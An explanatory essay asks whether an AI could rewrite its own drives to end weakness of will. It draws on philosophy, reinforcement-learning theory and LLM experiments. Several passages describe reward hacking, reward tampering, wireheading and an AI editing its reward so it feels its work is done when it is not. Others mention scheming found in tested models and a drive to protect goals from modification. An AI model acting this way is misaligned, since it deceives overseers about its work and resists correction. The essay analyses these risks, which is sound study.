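# The "Perfectly Motivated" AI: Could an AI Rewrite Its Drives to Match Its Actions?

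## The idea and the terms needed to test it

A perfectly motivated agent is one whose drives never conflict with the action it has judged best. A drive is a built-in or trained tendency that makes some actions or outcomes attractive before any planning. Hunger is a drive in people, and an attraction to novelty could be one in a machine. People's drives often conflict with their plans. For example, someone may plan to finish a tax return but clean the kitchen instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia: acting against one's judgement of what is best. Many people who discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it would not have this problem, because it could rewrite its motives until it wanted to do whatever it had decided to do. This idea has no single author or settled name, and people mostly mention it in passing.

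Suppose a research institute gives an AI the job of transcribing 200,000 handwritten weather logs. The logs are nearly identical and hard to read, and there is no shortcut. The AI's planner, the part that compares the long-run results of possible actions, ranks steady transcription above anything else it could do. But earlier training left the AI with a strong pull towards unfamiliar material, which rainfall figures rarely provide. Whenever a log mentions a shipwreck, the AI stops transcribing to read about shipwrecks. A human clerk would make coffee and promise herself a walk at noon. The AI instead raises the internal setting that controls how attractive it finds copying rainfall figures accurately, and goes back to work wanting to do it. This is an example of self-editing, which is an agent's deliberate change to its own drives, goals or reward function.

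### Where the picture appears in print

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) comes closest to stating the idea. It surveys the possible advantages of digital minds over human ones. A digital mind is either an upload (a human mind moved into software) or an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built from scratch. One possible advantage is a modifiable motivation system. Sotala observes that people suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and that a mind that did not tire of its work would have a clear advantage in optimisation power, his term for a general ability to achieve goals. This advantage would not necessarily make the mind happier.

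Sotala describes several ways to get a tireless worker, two of them taken from earlier work by Carl Shulman. In the first, an operator copies an upload while it is rested and motivated, runs the copy until it tires, then deletes it and starts again from the same snapshot. This doesn't change the upload's motives. In the second, someone edits the upload's brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. This is much closer to the weather logs story, though Sotala leaves open whether the upload or its owner does the editing. He adds that an AGI might never need boredom at all. The full story, in which an AGI finds a job dull and removes its own boredom, is therefore an extension of his passage. It draws on another part of the same survey, where he argues that a digital mind with access to its source code could change how it thinks, provided it understood its own architecture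 well enough to choose sensible changes.

He also gives two warnings. First, a mind that can edit its motives may wirehead, changing itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it is not. His example is an upload that escapes the stress of its friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. It may then no longer want to repair the damage. Second, even a mind that avoids wireheading could become worse at pursuing its original goals if it changes its motives. As safeguards, he suggests formal proofs that a change leaves current goals intact, or long trials on modified copies.

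The contrast with human limits comes up again in a LessWrong discussion, *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* Simple models of agents tend to assume that a decision-maker can choose anything it likes without losing control of its own hardware. A person who chooses to diet or to work on an unrewarding problem sometimes does lose control. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the assumption might fit powerful AIs better than people, since AIs will be able to modify themselves in ways that people find difficult. Humans, he wrote, have "no magic-bullet super-Adderall" (Adderall is an amphetamine prescribed for attention disorders). The opening post tentatively suggests that even an AI with great powers of self-modification would not get this control automatically, partly because it would keep running into new ideas that might unsettle its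 aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a variant in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk. They imagine an AI that inspects its own curiosity, feels no fondness for it, and replaces it with explicit deliberation about what is worth finding out. Given the weather logs, such an AI would delete its attraction to novelty rather than develop an interest in rainfall. Scott Alexander describes another variant in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, which contrasts the single-minded AIs of many risk stories with earlier systems that might have weak wills, as people do.

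Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* has a more extreme case in Peer, a software mind who has modified himself to find carving table legs fascinating and has 162,329 of them in a warehouse. Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty* and finds the scene horrifying, because Peer can learn nothing from the next table leg that he couldn't learn from the earlier ones. An important difference is that the weather-log AI makes a judgment first and then changes its tastes to match, whereas Peer's tastes serve no plan, because a program he calls his exoself imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals.

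Selection could also produce keen workers. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses whether emulated human workers would be happy working all the time. One consideration is that employers would probably select people who already like work. The workforce might then look perfectly motivated even though none of the workers had edited their own drives.

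### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the terms needed to make the idea precise come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, using numerical scores for how well it is doing. The standard definitions are in the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*.

A **policy** is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to take the bus when it rains and cycle otherwise. A policy can be a simple table of stimuli and responses, or it can involve a long search through possible futures. Sutton and Barto point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, so if an AI rewrites its internals without changing its policy, an observer will see no difference.

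A **reward function** is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. A parent who pays a child a coin for each made bed uses a crude one. Training uses this number to adjust the policy. If low reward follows an action, the system becomes less likely to choose that action in the same situation. Barto, in the handbook article *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the number carries little information, because it evaluates the action taken without telling the learner which action would have been best.

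A **value function** estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation. Sitting in a dentist's chair brings low reward at the time, but it can still have high value because months without toothache follow. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how things are going. Agents choose actions by value, which is much harder to determine than reward because they must estimate it repeatedly from experience.

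**Discounting** sets how much later rewards count. In the usual formula the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. Put the discomfort of a filling today at 4, and that of the toothache it would prevent, twelve months from now, at 10. If γ is 0.9 per month, the toothache weighs 10 × 0.9¹², or about 2.8, and the agent skips the dentist. If γ is 0.99 it weighs about 8.9, and the agent goes. The agent that skips is short-sighted, but it is not weak-willed, because it does exactly what its own calculation recommends. Weakness of will needs a second influence on action that disagrees with the calculation.

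A **final goal** is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is something it wants only as a means. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a person likes orange juice for itself and opens the car door only to go and get some. The line blurs in people, since a driver may grow attached to the route after a hundred trips and miss it after moving away. The weather-log case is ambiguous in the same way. The AI might come to find transcription pleasant while still regarding it as a means to a finished archive, or it might come to want copied rainfall figures for their own sake. Intelligence would not obviously rule out the second outcome. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

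### Which part of the system is the drive?

People who discuss an AI "rewriting its drives" rarely specify what the AI would rewrite. A drive could be in the reward function, the value function or the policy, and the same intention leads to different results depending on which one the AI rewrites.

If the drive is in the reward function, the AI changes what is rewarded. Where reward only adjusts the policy during training, the change takes effect as training continues, and a system that has stopped training could change its reward function and behave exactly as before. The edit would take effect immediately only if the planner used the reward function to score its options. But then the edit would also change which action the planner ranked best, which was supposed to stay fixed.

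Editing the value function has nearly the opposite drawback, since it works immediately and may then wear off. A common learning rule, which Barto sets out, updates the estimated value V(s) of a situation s after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The bracket measures how far the old estimate missed, and the rule moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened. Suppose the AI overwrites its value for "a log on the desk" from 0 to 10, while the reward function still gives no reward for copying logs. If we ignore the distant reward for the finished archive and set α to 0.1, each log reduces the inflated value by a tenth, leaving about 4.8 after seven logs. The AI's new motivation fades unless it also switches off learning or changes the reward.

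A drive in the policy is closer to a reflex or a habit. The AI could make transcription its automatic response to a log, and it would then work steadily without otherwise finding the work attractive. An observer would find it hard to tell this AI from one that had come to love rainfall figures.

Human drives are not neatly separate from planning either. In the LessWrong discussion, Byrnes offers the "hot take" that people almost exclusively do what is immediately rewarding. On this view, human planning always relies on drives, and people complete long projects because innate drives can make planning, and carrying out a plan, feel good at the time. For example, someone saving for a house wins approval for the plan and again for the first deposit.

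Another established use of the word is different. Omohundro (2008) uses "drives" for tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless someone deliberately counteracts them, such as a tendency to improve itself or to protect its utility function (its measure of how good outcomes are) from modification. Those tendencies arise from goal-seeking, whereas a pull towards shipwrecks interferes with it.

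### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Three more terms describe ways for reward and real success to come apart.

- **Reward hacking** is scoring well by exploiting flaws in a reward function that is left as it is. In their chapter on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of such learning problems, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even at the cost of the game.
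- **Reward tampering** is altering the process that produces the reward, whether the reward function or its inputs. A pupil who pads an essay because the teacher marks by length is hacking; one who logs in to the school's computer and changes the mark is tampering.
- **Wireheading** is securing the inner signal of success without the success it is meant to track, as Sotala's upload does with its imaginary living friends.

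Textbook theory rules out tampering by assumption. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as outside the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it doesn't control the computation. A physical machine might not satisfy this assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite observation, that an agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough means of acting can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code.

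### The argument in five premises

With these terms the picture becomes an argument that one can check a piece at a time.

1. An AI's drives can pull against its plans.
2. The AI can reach those drives and rewrite them.
3. It would have reason to do so.
4. The result is an agent that wants what it does and acts without inner resistance.
5. This rewriting is the same kind of act as reward tampering.

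The claim that drives and plans can conflict is about how AI systems are built, and it requires at least two influences on action. An AI whose every action came from a single calculation would have no such conflict to remove. The claim about access combines two abilities, because an AI might be able to edit its own files without knowing which numbers in them make it interested in shipwrecks.

Whether the AI has a reason to make the edit depends on what it already wants. Time spent on shipwrecks is a loss by the planner's standards, which is a reason to make the edit. Goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its current final goals from being changed, is a reason against it. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the pull towards novelty is merely a tool the AI happens to have or part of what it values for its own sake.

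The premise about the result is that the agent wants to do what it does and that nothing in it resists. An AI that had only deleted its curiosity might have nothing in it resisting the work, but it would not obviously want to do the work. The weather-log AI has fitted its tastes to transcription, but a "perfectly" motivated agent would also need tastes that fit whatever it was assigned next.

The comparison with reward tampering could be wrong even if everything before it is right. It still matters a great deal, because AI developers try to prevent tampering, while in the picture, self-editing is an advantage. If the two are the same kind of act, then an AI that can edit its drives to get the weather logs copied could also give itself the satisfaction of a finished archive when most of the logs haven't been copied.

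## Whether an AI has drives that pull against its plans

The argument starts from the claim that an AI's drives can pull against its plans. Human drives plainly do this, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how. Their explanations help show what we would have to find in an AI to conclude that its drives can do the same.

### Acting against one's own judgement

The American philosopher Donald Davidson began his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* with two claims that look true. The first is that if people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more. The second is that if people want to do one action more than another, and believe they are free to do either, they will do the one they want more if they intentionally do one of the two. Together these claims seem to rule out weakness of will, yet people seem to show it all the time.

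In one of Davidson's examples, a man is in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and missing one night will hardly matter, whereas getting up could keep him awake. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. He is tempted by what feels like a duty, so weakness of will can't simply mean giving in to pleasure.

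Davidson's solution is to separate two judgements. The man judges conditionally that staying in bed is better, given all the reasons he has considered, but he also judges unconditionally that brushing is better, and his action follows this second judgement. He can hold both without contradicting himself. He is still irrational, because he breaks the principle that one should act on the judgement that takes in all of one's reasons. Some later philosophers thought this left out the most striking case, in which the man concludes without qualification that staying in bed is better and gets up anyway.

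A programmer could easily build a machine with this sort of split by writing one module that ranks the options and another that picks an action without consulting the ranking. But the ranking might not count as the machine's own judgement. If someone installed a thermostat and, next to it, an unconnected program that ranked room temperatures, nobody would call the thermostat weak-willed for keeping the room at a temperature the program ranked low. A lapse counts as weakness of will only if the ranking normally guides what the machine does.

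### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, drew a distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that fits self-editing closely. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular desire, or to be moved to act by it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but he acts on the craving. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it, and would try to bring it back if it began to fade. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

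A reader of Astral Codex Ten, which published Scott Alexander's essay on willpower, made a similar point about chocolate. A food snob says he loves fine chocolate, while a dieter says he feels an urge to eat it. The reader thought they were describing essentially the same thing, which the food snob accepts as his own and the dieter treats as foreign to him.

The weather-log AI begins as something like the unwilling addict, drawn to shipwrecks against its own preference, and then gives itself a desire it approves of. To do this, it must be able to prefer some of its drives to others. A wanton AI, which has no such preferences, might switch between rainfall and shipwrecks forever and never be inclined to edit itself. The planner's concern about lost time would be enough, since the preference need not be deep.

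### Why an ideal maximiser has nothing to fix

Economists and decision theorists often describe an ideal agent as one that maximises expected utility. For each action a, it adds up how good every possible outcome o would be, weighted by how likely a makes it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the weather-log AI works this way and its utility function U assigns some value to satisfying curiosity. An hour of transcription is worth 60 points and an hour of reading about shipwrecks is worth 40, so the AI transcribes. Its curiosity doesn't pull it away from that work, because the 40 points were already counted and nothing outside the totals affects what the AI does. If reading about shipwrecks were worth 80 points, the AI would do that instead. Its employer might call it distracted, but it would have no conflict to remove because it would still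 be doing what it judged best.

So the picture of an AI that rewrites its drives only applies to agents that depart from this ideal, for example by having preferences that shift with time. Another of the blog's readers suggested that willpower is nearly always about short-term and long-term objectives, and saw no obvious reason why an AI would have that conflict. An odd discounting rule would be enough to create it. Psychologists often describe human impatience by dividing the size of a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay. In the simplest version, the reward is divided by one plus the delay in days. Ten days ahead, a reward of 6 is worth 6/11, or about 0.55, and a reward of 10 that comes two days later is worth 10/13, or about 0.77, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the tenth day arrives, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger about 3.3, so the agent abandons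 its plan. Like the agent that skips the dentist, it follows its own calculation throughout, so this is a change of mind rather than weakness of will. But its earlier self would have had a reason to change the discounting rule.

The other departure is the one the argument needs, a second influence on action that is separate from the agent's ranking of its options.

### Reflexes first and a planner later

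*Willpower, Human and Machine* explains how training could produce that second influence. Alexander starts with evolution, which first gave organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later gave animals drives that they had to learn how to satisfy. His own hunger came from evolution, for example, but he had to discover that opening the fridge and eating Swiss cheese would satisfy it. He guesses that in people, a planning module competes with older instincts. Which side wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has had more reinforcement.

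He expects something similar in an AI that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. His account has four steps.

1. Training first produces shortcuts and reflexes for the task.
2. With more training, some of these combine into a planner, which sits on top of the reflexes without replacing them.
3. The new planner is worse than the reflexes at most things. The system therefore has to learn a rule for when to rely on which, and at first this rule heavily favours the reflexes.
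4. As the planner improves, training should move the rule in its favour. If the rule lags behind, reflexes will still control some situations that the planner would handle better.

This could explain why shipwrecks distract the weather-log AI from copying. Suppose it first trained on mixed bundles of letters, maps and ledgers, where attending to anything unusual usually earned reward and so became a reflex. Its planner developed later. The longest training task ran to a few hundred pages, so training never covered how to decide between planner and reflex at the 150,000th nearly identical log. When a shipwreck turns up there, the AI attends to it by reflex, even though its planner ranks copying higher.

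Alexander offers this as a guess, without experimental evidence, and it assumes that training produces internal planners. He also expects the AI's weakness of will to be temporary. This complicates the idea of an AI making itself a perfect worker, because if more training gradually gives the planner control, the AI could lose its weakness of will without editing itself.

Some of Alexander's readers doubted that AIs would go through a weak-willed stage. One expected developers to notice a daydreaming AI and switch it off. That seems right for severe cases, but a pull that took up two per cent of working time might persist for years. Another proposed that weak will evolved in people because it let them break rules to their own advantage while feeling sincerely ashamed. On that theory, an AI would be unlikely to develop weak will unless its training rewarded the same kind of self-deception.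 Alexander's mechanism, however, doesn't require weak will to be useful, only a planner that develops late and a rule that is slow to give its plans weight.

### Several goals, or two ways of judging

A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a more basic objection, that all computation is single-minded. On this view, neither an AI nor a person can really have a weak will, and what looks like weakness is "just the existence of multiple goals".

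The number of goals an AI has doesn't determine whether its drives pull against its plans. An expected-utility maximiser can have a hundred goals and no inner conflict, because it adds them all into one total. Davidson's man in bed has at least two goals, sleep and clean teeth, but he is weak-willed because he has already weighed them and then acts against the result. The objection would succeed only if such a result never existed separately from the action.

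Even an AI with one goal can have drives that pull against its plans, as another reader showed with the example of old-fashioned chess programs. These programs have a quick evaluation, which scores a position as it stands, and a slow search, which works through possible moves and replies. If the evaluation counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, taking a pawn with the queen looks like a gain of 1. But searching one move further may show that the opponent can then take the queen, for a net loss of 8. The two methods then lead to different moves, although both serve the goal of winning. The program relies on its search when it has plenty of time, but plays whatever looks best when time is short. The reader thought this was not too different from human willpower.

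A chess program that is short of time takes the pawn because it has not finished the search, so it has no better judgement to act against. To be weak-willed, it would have to complete the search, find that taking the pawn loses the queen, and take it anyway. No sensible programmer would write that rule, but in Alexander's account training produces it, and the rule could keep favouring the quick method after the slow one has become more reliable.

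### What language models do with what they know

Large language models often correctly say what to do and then do something else. A model may fail to apply what it knows, as a pupil who knows a rule of French grammar may forget to use it in an exam. Or it may have conflicting motives, like a pupil who knows the answer but writes a wrong one because his friends would laugh at him for being clever. Self-editing is supposed to remove conflicts of motive. To show such a conflict in a model, an experimenter would need to keep the model's judgement fixed, vary the strength of the competing motive, and see whether the action changed.

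Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, set out to measure weakness of will with a preliminary test called the Akrasia Benchmark. Its 132 questions cover facts such as capital cities, simple arithmetic, and common misconceptions. Yang put each question to a model in four ways: plainly, reworded, after about 250 tokens (short chunks of text) of distracting filler, and with a temptation to answer wrongly. The temptation was a claim that many people give another answer, a decoy in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Only questions the model had answered correctly in the plain version counted towards the scores.

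Yang's main results cover three small models, each with four ways of sampling its answers. Rewording and filler made almost no difference, with the models staying correct on 98 to 100% of the questions, but under temptation they stayed correct on 83 to 97%. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, at 83 to 88%, while Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 96 or 97%. In a wider comparison, larger models tended to resist the appeal to popular opinion better but did slightly worse on the leading questions. Yang calls the benchmark too easy and the method "way too simplistic".

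The contrast with the filler condition shows that temptation has an effect beyond distraction, but not that the model still held the right answer when it gave the wrong one. A model that reads that many people say London may have changed its answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) defines the corresponding fault in belief as believing something while also believing that one's present evidence does not justify it. Both beliefs must be present together, and different answers to two different prompts don't establish that. So the benchmark can show that a model sometimes fails to use what it knows, but not that its motives conflict.

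The same problem affects a second observation in Yang's paper. Yang asked 11 leading models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered, and all 11 rejected it. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, had found behaviour consistent with scheming in four of them. Yang takes this as a strong indication of akrasia. But rejecting scheming in general, in one conversation, does not show that a model judged a particular act of deception to be wrong and then committed it.

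### Reasoning correctly and pressing the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared reasoning and action within a single response. They gave Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, a game with several buttons, each of which pays out randomly around its own unknown average. A good player has to try all the buttons before settling on one. The researchers told the model to follow a standard method, the upper confidence bound rule. In the version that the model wrote out, each button's score is

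average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all the presses so far and n the presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed, and an untried button scores infinity.

Over 64 games of 50 presses, 87% of the model's calculations put the right button on top. Yet even when the calculation was right, the model pressed the top-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it was greedy, meaning that it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share.)

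In one sample response, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and should have high priority. It then wrote that green, which it had already pressed several times, had the highest score, and pressed green again. The mistake came between the calculation and the final verdict. The model's action agreed with that verdict, whereas Davidson's man gets up against his. The experiment measures failure to act on knowledge much more tightly than Yang's does, but it provides no evidence of a rival motive, because a faulty last step would produce the same percentages as a strong attraction to familiar buttons.

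Another result from the same study looks more like one of Alexander's reflexes. The researchers filled the record of earlier presses with up to 100 repetitions of one button. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, copied the most frequent choice 96% of the time, even when the record contained a better one. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the models copy because they were first trained to imitate text. If so, the copying is a habit from early training that persists when it no longer helps and that larger models mostly lose, much as Alexander's account would predict.

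The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for payouts to improve both their reasoning and their choices. Both models lost less compared with ideal play, and the 2B model tried about 12% more of the buttons. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In effect, the researchers gave the model a drive towards novelty, which is the drive that gets in the weather-log AI's way.

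According to the paper's abstract, training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But the researchers report only how much the trained models explored, how much they lost and how often they copied. They compared the 27B model's calculations with its actions before any such training, so it is unclear whether training made the models follow their own calculations more often. The percentages may also not hold for systems much stronger than Gemma 2, which dates from 2024.

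### Inconsistent errors in stronger models

More recent work has asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that answers 3 every time has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

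They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still markedly more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

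These results count against the idea that a capable AI will fail only by single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where the training objective was badly specified.

The measure doesn't track weakness of will. If the weather-log AI stopped at every shipwreck, its lapses would be consistent, so they would count as bias despite the conflict behind them. Skipping lines at random would count as variance, although no drive was causing it, and an AI that rewrote its motives would still skip lines. Averaging over several attempts would help more. In the researchers' test, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts they averaged, though they point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again.

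### When the pull is worth keeping

On this picture, any pull against the planner is a defect. Agolli uses a case about belief to cast doubt on this. An AI agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A highly reliable evaluator then warns that such investigations usually go wrong, though it can't point to an error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

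The best argument for always deferring to warnings is that the agent can't tell misleading ones from accurate ones, and most are accurate, so it will do better over many cases by deferring. Agolli replies that this may not hold for an artificial agent, because the process that keeps or drops conclusions may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the assessing part can't access. In that case, overruling the assessment can be a skill. Training the agent to make the two agree could destroy that skill or teach the assessing part to approve whatever the agent keeps.

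The same could be true of a drive. Logs that mention shipwrecks often record violent storms, which break instruments and leave gaps and crossings-out in the columns. The AI's attraction to these logs might make it slow down on the pages where routine copying goes wrong, even if its planner has no estimate of that benefit. If it deleted the attraction, the AI would work more steadily but make more mistakes on those pages.

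## Four ways to rewrite a reward function so that it fits an action

An AI that rewrites its reward function to make a dull job attractive may also change which plan its planner ranks best. Whether it does depends on which numbers it changes, and making an AI's desires match its actions could mean at least four different edits. After one of these the AI does the job willingly, but after the others it may repeat half of the job forever, avoid finishing it or never start.

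### A task small enough to work out by hand

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent begins in a state called Start, where it can choose Work or Idle. Work gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state called Middle. Idle gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent at Start. At Middle, Finish gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, while Return gives no reward and leads back to Start. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

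The best plan is to work and then finish. From Middle it is worth 10, and from Start it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Idling for ever is worth only 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, idling for ever would be worth 50 and would be the best plan.

A far-sighted agent maximises the discounted total reward, so it works and then finishes. A short-sighted agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so it idles for 0.5 instead of working for −1. The weather-log AI is like both agents in one machine, and a successful edit would make its short-sighted pull favour the same actions as its far-sighted planner.

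Edit A rewards the agent for progress. Edit B adds a bonus for reaching Middle. Edit C rewards everything equally, and Edit D rewards whatever the agent was already doing. The table shows the reward for each action after each edit, and what the two agents then do from Start.

| | Work | Idle | Finish | Return | Short-sighted agent | Far-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | idles | works, then finishes |
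| Edit A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −2.8 | works, then finishes | works, then finishes |
| Edit B (bonus of 4) | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | works, then finishes | goes back and forth for ever |
| Edit C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | has no preference | never finishes |
| Edit D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | idles | idles |

### Edit A: paying for progress

Edit A changes each reward by adding 0.9 times the value of the next situation and subtracting the value of the current one. Under the best plan, these values are 8 at Start, 10 at Middle and 0 once the task is over.

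- Work: −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0
- Idle: 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.3
- Finish: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0
- Return: 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −2.8

Each new reward measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. Idling for one step loses 0.8 by delaying a plan worth 8, but it earns 0.5, so it falls short by 0.3. The short-sighted agent now works, because working gets a reward of 0 and idling gets −0.3. It then finishes, because finishing gets 0 rather than −2.8.

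The far-sighted agent's plan doesn't change, and this is no accident of the numbers. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a certain kind of reward to any task without changing the best policy. The designer picks a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each situation s a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

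whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Edit A is the special case in which the potential is the value of the best plan.

The proof, of which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has a short version, consists of adding up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. If the path is infinite and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state.

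In the example, the extra reward is 1 for Work and −10 for Finish, so it changes the best plan's total by 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. The extra reward for idling is −0.8 at each step, which also adds up to −8 after discounting if the idling goes on for ever. Every course of action loses the same 8 points, so the best plan falls from 8 to 0, idling for ever falls from 5 to −3, and their order stays the same.

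An agent can't avoid this by repeating a loop. A single step may carry a positive extra reward, as Work does. But Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the discounted sum around a loop still reduces to the same constant. If the agent goes back and forth between Start and Middle for ever, it gains 1 on each outward trip and loses 2.8 on each return, and the discounted total is again −8.

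For tasks that end, the potential must also be 0 once the task is over. If the AI gave the finished task a potential of −10, the reward for Finish would be 10 − 9 − 10 = −9 instead of 0. Working and finishing would then be worth about −8.1, so the far-sighted agent would prefer to idle, which is worth −3.

#### What the agent has to know first

To calculate the numbers in Edit A, the AI must already know how good each situation is, so the edit gives it no new information about what to do. The edit puts the planner's conclusion into the immediate reward, where a reflex can respond to it.

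*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the order of policies stays the same however wrong the potential is, so the far-sighted agent can tolerate a bad estimate. But a bad estimate can keep the short-sighted agent idle. If the AI wrongly puts the value of Middle at 5, Work gives a reward of −1 + 4.5 − 8 = −4.5 and Idle still gives −0.3, so the short-sighted agent idles as before. It chooses Work only if the AI estimates that Middle is better than Start by more than about 1.67 points; the true difference is 2.

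Rough estimates are often available. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a grid in which every step carries a penalty of 1 and an attempted move goes the intended way 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. Each attempt therefore makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a fair estimate of the remaining penalty. For the weather logs, a usable potential might be the number of different logs in the archive, which rises when the AI copies a new log but not when it copies an old one again.

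A correct potential would not wear off the way the inflated value of "a log on the desk" did. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Wiewiora that explains why. In a simple learner that chooses by estimated value, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on behaviour as leaving the rewards alone and using the potentials as the starting estimates. Learning changes only the estimates that the rewards don't support, so a starting estimate of 8 for Start would survive, since the best plan does earn 8.

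#### Errors in the edited rewards

An AI could also get the edited rewards slightly wrong, which is more dangerous than starting from a wrong potential. In reinforcement learning, the exact version of these rewards is called the optimal advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a system learns an approximate version from people's preferences and then treats it as a reward function. They argue that this often happens when developers train language models on human preferences, because people tend to judge how good a decision was and the software treats their judgement as a reward.

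Suppose small errors in the worked example change the reward for Work from 0 to 0.2 and the reward for Idle from −0.3 to 0.1. The short-sighted agent still works, because 0.2 is more than 0.1, and then finishes. The far-sighted agent never leaves Start, because idling now gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever, which is worth 1 in total.

Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned number against one that treated the numbers as rewards and planned ahead. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the direction of the difference matched a prediction about loops. The planning agent never ended the task if it could earn a positive total by going round some loop, and if every loop lost points, it ended the task even when it should have carried on. When they shifted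 the numbers so that the best action in each situation scored 0, the two agents performed alike in all 90 worlds.

They conclude that it is simpler to act on the numbers directly than to use them as rewards. Likewise, an AI would not need to rewrite its rewards with Edit A if its planner could take control at any time. The edit is useful when a reflex sometimes acts before the planner does.

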